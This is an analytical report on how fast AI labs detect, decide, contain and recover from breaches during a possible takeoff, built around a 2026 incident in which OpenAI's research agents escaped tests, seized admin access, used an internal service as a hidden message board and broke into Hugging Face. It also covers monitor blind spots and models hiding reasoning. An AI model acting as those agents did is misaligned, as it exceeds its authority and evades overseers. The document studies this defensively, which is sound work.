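A lab that decides every month how far to trust a new model will sometimes misjudge, and even strict defences let some attackers through. The harm then depends on how quickly the lab responds. A response has four intervals: from the breach to its detection, from detection to a decision, from the decision to containment (when the attacker can do no further harm), and from containment to a safe restart.

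### What a day of delay costs

In the worked example with r = 1.2, a takeoff fits 64 months of ordinary progress into 5.5 months, so an average day brings about 12 ordinary days of progress. Because progress accelerates, this figure rises from about 8 during the first doubling of software to about 18 during the eighth.

In the *AI 2027* forecast, Dean expects the US government to discover a theft of the leading model's weights within a month. In 30 days of the takeoff, the lab would make about a year's worth of ordinary progress. The thief would make as much only if it had a similar number of chips and used them with equal skill. If research output is proportional to the number of AI researchers, a thief with a tenth of the lab's chips would make about five weeks' worth of ordinary progress in that time.

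A thief who still has access to the lab's network can also wait for the lab's next model and copy it. If the lab discovers the first theft, it can prevent the second.

Under Eth and Davidson's higher estimate of ordinary progress, one day of the takeoff brings as much progress as four to five ordinary days, so a 30-day delay is equivalent to about four months at the ordinary rate.

### How long OpenAI took

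The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents provides dates for all four intervals, most of them from OpenAI's technical report. The second row concerns an earlier breach, in which agents took over Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software.

| Interval | Events in 2026 | Length | Ordinary progress in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to detection | Agents reach the internet on 8 July; an alert leads to their discovery on 19 July | 11 days | 4 months |
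| Detection to decision | An alert on 27 June; OpenAI takes Artifactory offline on 5 July | 8 days | 3 months |
| Decision to containment | First measures on 20 July; OpenAI stops all use of the research model on 25 July | 5 days | 2 months |
| Containment to restart | The largest reinforcement learning run restarts on 28 August | 34 days | 13 months |

### Finding the intruder

Eleven days is slightly better than usual. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an annual summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that intrusions in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days. For espionage the median was 122 days, or two-thirds of a six-month takeoff. Some intruders stayed hidden for nearly 400 days by installing a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on equipment such as routers, which often cannot run ordinary security software. Companies that kept their logs for only 90 days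 could no longer see how the attackers had got in.

These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found, so the true times are probably longer. A leading lab would watch its network more closely than most companies do, but it would also face better spies.

In 48% of Mandiant's cases, the first evidence came from outside the organisation. Outside information mattered at OpenAI too. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its data, unaware that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after finding in the agents' files passwords and keys that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face was quicker than OpenAI. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it cut the agents off on 13 July, two days after they entered its main systems.

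The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked improved sharing of incident information as their second most important priority for AI security. A lab in a takeoff might resist sharing, because a report of a break-in could reveal to rivals what the lab was working on.

AI can probably shorten this interval more than any other, because it can read every log and every agent's records as they appear. It can't help where no records exist, such as when an employee memorises a training recipe and repeats it at home.

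### Deciding to act

OpenAI noticed the earlier breach within a day. Agents gained administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents kept their access until their own traffic crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents got out through a different flaw the next day.

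One OpenAI team saw the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several early signs like these that the company missed or failed to act on.

AI could have put these reports together in minutes. It would have helped less with the decision that followed, because somebody had to be willing to stop valuable work on incomplete evidence. A lab can give software the authority to do that, but it then has to accept some unnecessary stops.

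### Stopping and restarting

On the first morning of containment, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It also disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. OpenAI did not finish shutting down the model itself until 25 July, and on 29 July it found another copy from the same family still running.

The company has since built a central off switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every research job running a model and halts its output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The system is also designed to stop the models if it fails. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI also stops a training run, without waiting for a human decision, if monitoring finds that the model has reached the internet.

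This could cut the time needed to contain a lab's own agents from days to less than a minute. It would not stop a thief who was already running stolen weights elsewhere. Agents can also leave material outside the lab's reach, as OpenAI's did when they stored passwords and attack tools in another company's service.

Restarting took longest. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised machines, then checked each kind of research job separately before letting it resume. AI can help by rewriting code and repeatedly attacking the new defences to test them. But a lab cannot rely on a suspect model to confirm its own safety, and may have to use an older, weaker one. The lab also needs time for small training runs that show how the new model behaves.

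An attacker can prolong this interval by destroying backups. Kutscher reports that ransomware gangs now target them deliberately, and advises companies to keep backups that nobody can alter, separate from the main login system. For a lab, those backups would include its training checkpoints.

### OpenAI's August measures

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out how the company meant to respond faster. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI had paused research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. When it published the post, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra.

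Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. The company said the measures were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. It had separately found that Astra might meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, so the 34-day wait for the largest run was partly a response to the new model.

In OpenAI's new monitoring system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more computing power. These examine the agent's actions, the events that led up to them and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can rule out a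 real problem within another 30 minutes.

With Control Room, a lab that met these targets would stop an agent about an hour after the first flag. An hour of the takeoff brings about as much progress as half a day at the ordinary pace. The eight days OpenAI took in June and July would bring three months' worth. The main obstacle then was deciding to stop, and the new rule addresses this by making staff prove that it is safe to continue.

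These figures are still targets, and they are a poor guide to how often the monitoring will catch a real attack. The 30 minutes begin only when the system flags something, so they don't cover attacks it misses. The system also monitors only OpenAI's models, so it would miss an employee copying files onto a storage drive. Ruiz writes in *Did OpenAI lose control?* that the company paused training a second time in September, after agents escaped a test environment and probed government websites.

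False alarms could overwhelm the staff. Suppose 100,000 agents each finish ten tasks a day. If monitoring wrongly raised a top-priority alert for one task in 100,000, staff would have ten false alarms a day to check. At one in 1,000, they would have 1,000 a day, and if each took a team 30 minutes to check, the lab would need at least 21 teams on duty at all times.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, though the figure varies widely between jobs. A lab with enough chips to run 100,000 unmonitored agents could run about 83,000 monitored ones. If research output is proportional to the number of agents, each doubling of software would take 20% longer, and the 5.5-month takeoff would last 6.6 months. A lab with a comfortable lead could accept that delay, but a rival that skipped monitoring would gain about a month.

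Monitoring may also get harder during a takeoff. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, warns that the company can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning. He explains that newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down and are better at manipulating what they do write. A lab that kept the same monitoring system for six months could detect less each month.

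### The dilemma of stopping

Suppose a lab is one month ahead of a rival that is progressing equally fast. If the lab stops all research for two weeks, it loses half its lead, and if it stops for 34 days, the rival overtakes it.

Whether a halt is worth this depends on the attack. If a spy has copied the weights, stopping research doesn't bring them back and gives the thief time to catch up, so the lab should close the spy's route and keep working. If someone has poisoned the training data, every further day of training may produce work that the lab has to throw away. If agents are still breaking into other systems, the lab needs to stop them at once, however much that disrupts research.

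On the first day, the lab may not know which of these has happened. A sensible first step is to stop the affected jobs and close their outside connections while unrelated research continues. OpenAI paused only part of its work in this way, and still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing its measures. If the flaw were in the model that powered most of the lab's AI researchers, far less research could continue.

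A lab that is ready to stop its research also gives saboteurs a new way to disrupt it. Someone who could fake the signs of an escape, or disable Control Room, might halt the research without damaging any chips. Frequent checkpoints would limit the loss to the time spent investigating, but after repeated false alarms, staff might start to ignore real ones.

### Rules made before the attack

OpenAI decided during the event in June to let the test run, but its August pause followed a rule it had already set. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical threshold. Staff still had to judge whether the evidence about Astra was strong enough, but they did not have to debate from scratch whether such a model justified a pause.

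Rules can also set the conditions for restarting, which protects a safety team from pressure to resume early. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its large run only after new security and safety requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra says such models must now pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. For a lab in a takeoff, this evaluation would matter more than a test before public release, because its newest models would start doing research long before customers saw them.

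People write rules for the dangers they expect, so the rules can miss others. The Critical threshold concerned Astra's abilities, but a different research model had driven the attack on Hugging Face. A rule requiring staff to stop any test in which an agent gained administrator access would have applied on 27 June, even if nobody understood what the agents were planning.

A company can also abandon its rule when following it becomes difficult. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It cited the effects of one developer pausing alone. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, quoted in Fortune (2025), which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system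 without comparable safeguards. These exceptions are reasonable for a company that fears a careless competitor, but they weaken the rules most when developers are competing most closely.

### Slowing down to gain time

A lab could also slow down before anything goes wrong. At half speed, the 5.5-month takeoff would last 11 months, one month less than Dean expects a lab to need to move from SL3 to SL5. The gain would be smaller in practice, because Dean's estimate assumes help from AI with superhuman hacking skills, and a slower lab would wait longer for that help.

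In the September 2026 essay, Pachocki argues for slowing down on broader grounds: current progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and no lab understands alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki wants voluntary slowdowns to become common until safety thresholds are shared across the industry. Outside auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce them, so that a company's caution would no longer depend on its own promises.

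The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Pachocki's essay appeared three days after OpenAI shipped GPT-6 Astra. The timing makes the essay weaker evidence of what OpenAI will do, but it doesn't weaken its argument.

A few weeks later, OpenAI did hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It confirmed the decision on 28 September, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Astra did worse than its predecessor on a test of staying within its authorised task and on another of accurately reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

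OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so its customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new model. The case shows that a safety test can stop a commercial launch at a leading lab. It is weaker evidence that a lab would stop its research, since a company can shelve a product and immediately start work on the next model.

One objection to slowing down is that rivals won't. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted, days before OpenAI announced its pause, that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. If the most careful lab pauses, a less careful one could take the lead. This objection is strongest when labs are close together. A lab six months ahead could spend two months on security and still lead, provided it knew how far behind its rivals were.

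Another objection is that defenders need stronger models, which Pachocki considers the best argument for continuing to train them quickly. Even while announcing the pause, he told reporters that OpenAI felt great urgency to prepare for similar models elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A pause can also shorten the defenders' head start. If open models are four months behind the leading lab and keep improving while it pauses for two months, the gap falls to two months.

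But a lab can use its latest model for defence without immediately training the next one. AI already finds flaws faster than organisations can install fixes, so extra time to install them would help more than a better model. A lab would need stronger models more if a hostile state were going through its own takeoff, because that state's attacks would keep improving during the pause. Pachocki also notes that past advances in alignment and monitoring came out of general AI research, so a lab that stopped all AI research would delay some of its own safety work.

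Both objections would be weaker if the leading labs slowed down together. In September, OpenAI said it would push for international standards on when and how AI development should slow or stop. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for joint action by the labs, backed by government incentives and monitoring. On 30 November, its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Like every lab that would rather not pause alone, OpenAI has a commercial interest in rules that also slow its competitors.

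A shared threshold for slowing down would have to be based on evidence that outsiders could check, such as results from agreed tests of internal models. Otherwise a lab could announce a pause and continue in secret.

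## What must be in place before the six months begin

A lab can't rely on its rivals to slow down with it, so it has to plan its security as if it will get no extra time. It can cut off a user's access in minutes, but constructing a shielded building or developing a chip with new security features takes years.

### How long each protection takes

The quickest entries in this table come from OpenAI's response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The others are targets or estimates by security specialists, and the last column is an inference from what the work involves.

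| Protection | Time to put in place | Basis | Could AI labour shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing accounts and permissions, closing connections | Hours to days | OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts on the first morning and took five days to stop using the model | Slightly, since the delay is mostly in deciding |
| Rebuilding machines and rechecking research jobs | Weeks | OpenAI restarted its largest run after 34 days | Yes |
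| Moving research onto isolated networks and switching on SL5, once the buildings, chips and staff are ready | Up to six months | Target set by Thiergart and colleagues | Yes, for most of the software |
| SL3, including limits on fast connections out of data centres | About a year | Gekker and colleagues | Partly |
| SL4 | Two to three years | Gekker and colleagues | Partly |
| Hardware that resists physical tampering by states | 18 months to four years | Gekker and colleagues | The design, but not the manufacturing |
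| Shielded buildings, new chip features, trusted suppliers, deep staff vetting | Years, with no figure for each | Thiergart and colleagues | Very little |
| SL5 from the beginning | At least five years, with government support | Gekker and colleagues | Partly |

The table is least precise about the slowest work. A lab could make that row more precise within weeks, at almost no cost, by asking builders and chip makers for delivery dates.

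Vetting is slow because a lab has to build the system before it can check anyone. Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five levels of sensitivity and have everyone fill in a private version of the form the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the person and their references. People at the highest level get a new check every 13 months, so more than half of them would go through a six-month takeoff without one. Continuous monitoring would have to catch any change between checks, and the draft leaves open how much monitoring privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow.

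### What AI could speed up

Defenders can save the most work on software. Nevo (2025), in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, notes that a leading lab can have billions of lines of code. Nevo wanted DARPA, the US military's research agency, to develop tools that rewrite programs, replace unsafe components and prove mathematically that the result behaves as intended. AI can now do much of this.

Rewriting security software also delays AI research less before a takeoff than during one. Agents assigned to this work are not improving models, and the progress lost grows as research speeds up. A lab that put 10% of its agents on security for the six months before a takeoff would lose about 18 days of progress at the ordinary pace. If it did so during the takeoff instead, it would lose several months of progress at that pace.

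Physical work limits how much time AI can save. Suppose a secure data centre takes 24 months, with 10 spent on design and software and 14 on construction. If AI makes the design and software work ten times as fast, the project still takes 15 months.

Chips have a similar limit, so Thiergart and colleagues advise labs to state their security needs while the maker is still planning the chip. A lab that waits until the chip is on sale has to accept the security features it has or wait for the next chip.

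Defenders can avoid some of the wait for hardware by stockpiling it in advance. Nevo suggests a national reserve of critical AI components, similar to the US petroleum reserve. A lab could also keep its own stock of network encryptors and tested spare parts. Stockpiling works less well for AI chips, which are expensive and soon fall behind newer ones.

Laws and trust are harder to build up in advance. An AI system could draft a vetting law in an afternoon, but legislators would still have to pass it, and an agency would then have to hire and train investigators. AI could also search an applicant's records quickly, but it could not produce the years of reliable work that make a lab willing to give someone access to its weights.

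### Counting back from the first day

A lab can find the latest safe date to start work on a protection by subtracting the time needed to put it in place from the date it must be working. If one job has to wait for another, the lab subtracts the time for both. It should also leave a margin for delays.

Suppose the takeoff begins on 1 January 2028. The date is illustrative, but it is close to some that companies have given. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI that builds its own successor could be as little as one to two years away.

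| Work | Total time | Latest start for 1 January 2028 | Finished if it starts on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on SL5 with everything ready | 6 months | July 2027 | July 2027 |
| Going from SL3 to SL5, on Dean's estimate | 12 months | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Reaching SL3 first, then SL5 on the same estimate | 2 years | January 2026 | January 2029 |
| Tamper-resistant hardware in 18 months, then switching on | 2 years | January 2026 | January 2029 |
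| Tamper-resistant hardware in four years, then switching on | 4.5 years | July 2023 | July 2031 |
| SL5 from the beginning | At least 5 years | January 2023 or earlier | January 2032 or later |

Most of the starting dates have already passed. The first row appears to leave enough time only because it assumes the slow work is already finished. The second row assumes a lab already at SL3, top-priority government help, and AI with superhuman hacking skills.

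Nobody knows when a takeoff would begin, so a lab also has to think in probabilities. If the chance of one beginning is 10% in any given year, a protection that takes five years to put in place has a 41% chance of arriving too late. The chance is 19% for one that takes two years and 5% for one that takes six months. Shortening the time from decision to completion therefore reduces the risk even if the lab's forecasts don't improve.

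For this reason, the SL5 Task Force's central aim is for labs to do the slow work early, so that they can switch on full protection within six months of choosing to. They would not have to follow the strictest rules until then.

If the work takes six months, a lab that made its choice on the first day of a six-month takeoff would finish on the last day, after its most valuable models had been exposed for months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a more ambitious range of three to six months. In the worked example with r = 1.2, a lab that needed only three months from the start of the takeoff would finish when its software was about 11 times as efficient as at the start. A lab that needed six months but made its choice two months before the takeoff began would finish at about 32 times, with three of the eight doublings still to come.

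A late decision would still be better than none. The lab would cut permissions and close connections in the first days, and each later step would make theft harder. The models it protected at the end would be the most valuable. But the lab would be moving its research onto new networks during the months when an interruption would set the work back most, and its managers would face pressure to delay the move.

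### How far to trust the estimates

Published estimates for reaching SL5 range from about a year to at least five years, partly because they start from different points. Dean's 12-month estimate starts from SL3, in a scenario where China has just stolen the leading US model and the government treats the problem as an emergency. Gekker and colleagues describe what labs could reasonably achieve from where they are now, and estimate that SL3 itself is about a year away.

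The 12-month figure is based on thin evidence. In January 2025, ten people at an online forecasting session gave a 33% chance that, if the US government found out that China had stolen a model with very strong hacking skills, it would step in urgently and bring security to SL5 within six months. Dean inferred from this that 12 months was a reasonable estimate. But someone could give a low answer because they expected the work to be slow or because they expected the government to hesitate, and the question does not separate the two.

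At a security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 27 of 30 people answered a poll question about a government that, at some point in the next six years, made AI security its "number one defense priority" and had more than $100 billion to spend. Fifteen disagreed that it would then take less than six months to bring SL5 to an entire frontier AI development effort, six agreed and six were neutral.

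A 56% majority in a group of 27 is a weak result. Even if the group had been a random sample of security professionals, the true share could easily have been anywhere from 37% to 72%. The respondents had also chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, so they may lean towards thinking the problem is hard. The question leaves the effort's starting level of security undefined, so one person may have imagined a lab with half-finished shielded buildings and another a lab in an ordinary office.

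Still, the question assumed generous amounts of money and attention. If most of a well-informed group doubts that even this would be enough, a lab should not expect to do better alone. In the same poll, 17 of the 27 agreed that no AI company would achieve SL5 for its weights without both legal pressure and government help.

The five-year estimate appears in both RAND's 2024 study and *AI Security Priorities*, but they are not independent sources, because Nevo led the first and was a senior author of the second. The estimate hasn't come down in two years, though that may only mean that nobody has recalculated it.

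The Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 lies in between, roughly two to four years after the draft standard came out in March 2026. That date is a goal, and groups often miss their goals. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, thinks that on the present path AI will probably reach the thresholds for automated research before labs reach SL5.

A cautious planner would treat the 12 months as the best case for a lab that is already at SL3 and has government support, and would allow several years for any other lab.

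### What would trigger the decision

Someone has to decide when to strengthen safeguards. The three leading American labs have written down levels of AI research ability that call for stronger safeguards, and the differences between those levels greatly affect the timing.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if the company has made a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and has kept this up for several months. This second test for "Critical" would come far too late in a six-month takeoff, because half the takeoff might be over before anyone could confirm the result. The "High" level would come early enough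 if the company required the right work once a model reached it.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's scale to recommend roughly SL3 once AI has substantially sped up AI progress, and roughly SL4 once AI can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. The draft SL5 standard was written for a lab at about the second stage, so DeepMind's strictest recommendation is one level below what the Task Force thinks necessary.

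Anthropic's 2025 policy set its upper threshold at two years of AI progress in one, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. The threshold applied whether the company had observed this speed-up or only expected it. Reaching it required security that could protect model weights from theft by states, which Gekker and colleagues note may include confidential computing.

In 2025, Nevo thought these promises were weak. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, DeepMind planned only SL2, which is not meant to stop organised criminals or insiders. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism more likely. These examples concern weapons rather than AI research, but they show that a company can recognise a danger without promising a defence to match it.

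In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and said that it had not observed the speed-up from current models. A lab that has to act months ahead needs a threshold that takes expected progress into account.

The filing may even have come early enough for a company to switch on SL5 over six months. In August, AI did 26% of Anthropic's research and development with little supervision. If that share rose by five percentage points a month, it would reach 90% in September 2027, ten months after the filing. At that rate, a company that began switching on SL5 in November would have finished about four months before then, though the share could rise much faster or slower.

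Labs probably had no complete set of defences to switch on, and the Task Force does not expect them to have one before 2028. Ten months is also too short for new chips or a shielded data centre. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so reaching the threshold doesn't by itself stop the research while the defences catch up.

Some preparations take a week and others take four years, so a lab can't start them all on the same trigger. It could start the slowest jobs now, without waiting for signs of a takeoff. It could begin a one-year programme once research had sped up by 50%, and the final switch-on once AI was doing, say, 60% of the research. If that share was rising by five points a month, the switch-on would begin six months before the share reached 90%. Permissions and outside connections could wait until the takeoff.

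Early triggers will sometimes be wrong. A lab might spend six months moving onto isolated networks and then find that progress had levelled off. It would have lost some research time and could relax the strictest rules.

### Who checks the trigger

AI companies now largely judge for themselves whether a takeoff has begun. They have the best information, but also the strongest incentive to conclude that it hasn't. METR found in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research was accelerating.

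Outside checks work, but they are slow. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, more than 40% of a six-month takeoff. If a review began only when a company announced it had crossed a threshold, the findings would arrive well after the lab needed to act.

Gekker and colleagues suggest a model from the nuclear industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site and also sends occasional visiting teams. Inspectors who already worked inside a lab and understood its measurements could confirm a trigger in days. They would need the same vetting as the lab's staff. Few people have the right mix of AI and security skills, and training more would take time, so preparing inspectors is another task that must start early.

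Governments are not yet well placed to judge a lab's account of an unreleased model. An Institute for Security and Technology survey report on AI in defence found that without its own benchmarks, the US government had to take claims about AI's abilities "on faith rather than measurement", according to Cybersecurity Dive. That finding was about buying AI for military use, but officials who can't measure what a product does will also struggle to assess a model that hasn't been released.

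### What only governments can supply

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues asked 14 people from industry, government and civil society to rate the importance of possible projects from 1 to 5. The leading projects scored almost the same: 46.89 points for a government strategy to deter attacks, 46.75 for sharing threat intelligence with labs and 46.00 for permission systems for AI agents.

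The scores are good evidence that these experts thought government action important, but the order of the list doesn't reliably show which action should come first. The researchers scored the five possible answers as −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 points before averaging them. One participant who changed a 4 to a 5 would therefore add at least six points to a project's average, more than the gap between first place and fourth.

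A second ranking divides importance by the effort a project needs and the number of groups already working on it. A public library of security tools and guidance ranked first, although its importance score was under 9. Neither ranking directly measures how long a project takes, so a planner who worked down either list could finish several useful projects and still start the slowest ones too late.

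Intelligence agencies know things about attackers that labs can't find out legally. A warning that a foreign service had recruited someone at a particular supplier could protect a lab more than another layer of encryption. To receive such warnings, a lab needs staff with clearances and rooms where they may read secret material. Nevo recommends faster clearances for key people in industry, and both regular and emergency reports on threats to AI systems. A lab that waited for a takeoff before applying for clearances might not receive a warning until after a theft.

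Governments can also look further into a person's background. Commercial checks mostly cover criminal records and past jobs, while clearance investigators also examine debts, foreign contacts and travel, and giving them a false answer can be a crime. Gekker and colleagues cite North Korean operatives who took remote IT jobs at American companies under stolen identities, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Thorough checks would also keep out some honest people. Leading labs employ many researchers from abroad, and the SL5 draft leaves open how to screen them to the same standard.

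American nuclear power shows that this can work in private companies. Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent for exceptions to employment law. An exception for AI labs would probably need legislation, so when Congress acts could matter more than anything the labs do.

Deterrence requires a plan but no construction. A government would decide in advance how to respond to the theft of a model or an attack on a data centre, for instance with sanctions. It would keep most of the plan secret and announce enough to discourage an attacker. Gekker and colleagues find that no US office is responsible for producing such a plan. They also warn that a public list of protected assets would show rivals what was worth stealing. The threat would do little to deter a state that expected a stolen model to give it a decisive lead, because no likely sanction would outweigh that lead.

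Some equipment is available only to governments and their contractors. The SL5 draft gives as examples the network encryptors that the National Security Agency (NSA) certifies for classified information and a programme of trusted chip factories. Access to government hackers is similarly limited. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every three months, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. A lab would then have two tests during a six-month takeoff, so the most useful ones would come before it.

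The largest requirement is money. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the US government own them, with companies helping to run them, much as they do at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Small pilot sites would come first, running finished models but not training them. They would show which parts of the design work, and could house a model found after training to be unexpectedly dangerous. A pilot site would help less in a takeoff, because within weeks the lab would replace the model housed there.

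Companies have two reasons to underspend on security. Much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, so a company gets only part of the benefit of preventing it. A company that spends heavily while its competitors don't may also fall behind. Governments can counter both with subsidies, contracts that require a certain level of security, or rules that apply to everyone.

Standards make such contracts and rules possible, since a government can't require SL5 until somebody has defined it. The SL5 draft starts from NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and lists what a lab must add. Many organisations already follow that catalogue, so they can see how much more they would need to do. Later versions of the draft will also compare SL5 with the US military's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information. NIST is separately drafting guidance for AI data centres.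 These documents don't bind a private company unless a law or contract refers to them, and they currently leave important numbers blank.

Government help also has drawbacks. A partnership may need stable funding for five years or more, but an election can end it sooner. A lab that depends on one government for its buildings, vetting and warnings becomes easier for that government to control, which could matter a great deal if the lab was about to have AI far more capable than any human researcher.

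### The case against starting early

The simplest argument for waiting is the expense. A takeoff may never come, or may take ten years, and the money would then have gone into shielded rooms that nobody needed rather than into ordinary security improvements, which protect against attacks happening now.

The value of the spending depends on how much damage a theft would do. Suppose the slow work costs $10 billion, there is a 20% chance of a takeoff while the work is still useful, and having it would cut the chance of a successful theft by 50 percentage points. The work would have a 10% chance of preventing a theft, so it pays for itself if a theft would do more than $100 billion of damage. If the company bore only a tenth of the damage, the total would have to exceed $1 trillion for the work to pay for itself for the company. A government could therefore reasonably fund the work if a theft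 would do between $100 billion and $1 trillion of damage, even though the company would have good reason not to.

Early designs may also be out of date by the time a lab needs them. Within a few years, models may be much smaller, training may run across several sites, or AI may need a kind of chip that doesn't fit the racks. This is a strong reason not to fill a secure data centre with equipment too soon. It is a weaker reason to delay buying land, arranging a power supply, shielding a building or setting up a vetting system, because those stay useful through several generations of chips.

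Strict security also slows researchers down, so a lab that adopted all of SL5 in 2027 would lose research time every day until the takeoff began. Nevo proposes developing the tools without necessarily using them. A lab can finish the building in advance, run it under ordinary rules that don't slow anyone's work, and tighten the rules when it has to.

To keep that option open, a lab has to practise using it, which takes some research time. The six-month target is untested, and a plan that has never been practised would probably take longer to carry out. If a lab moved a tenth of its research onto the isolated network for two weeks a year, it would lose about 0.4% of its annual research time, even if that research stopped completely. The lab would also learn which tools fail without an internet connection, which approvals take days and which keys are held by only one member of staff.

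The strongest reply to critics of early spending is to spend in stages. A lab can begin now by getting supplier quotes, applying for clearances and setting requirements for the next generation of chips, since these steps cost little and involve some of the longest waits. Pilot sites come next, and would show whether the full design is practical before anyone commits tens of billions of dollars to it. If progress in AI slows, the lab or the government can stop after the pilots.
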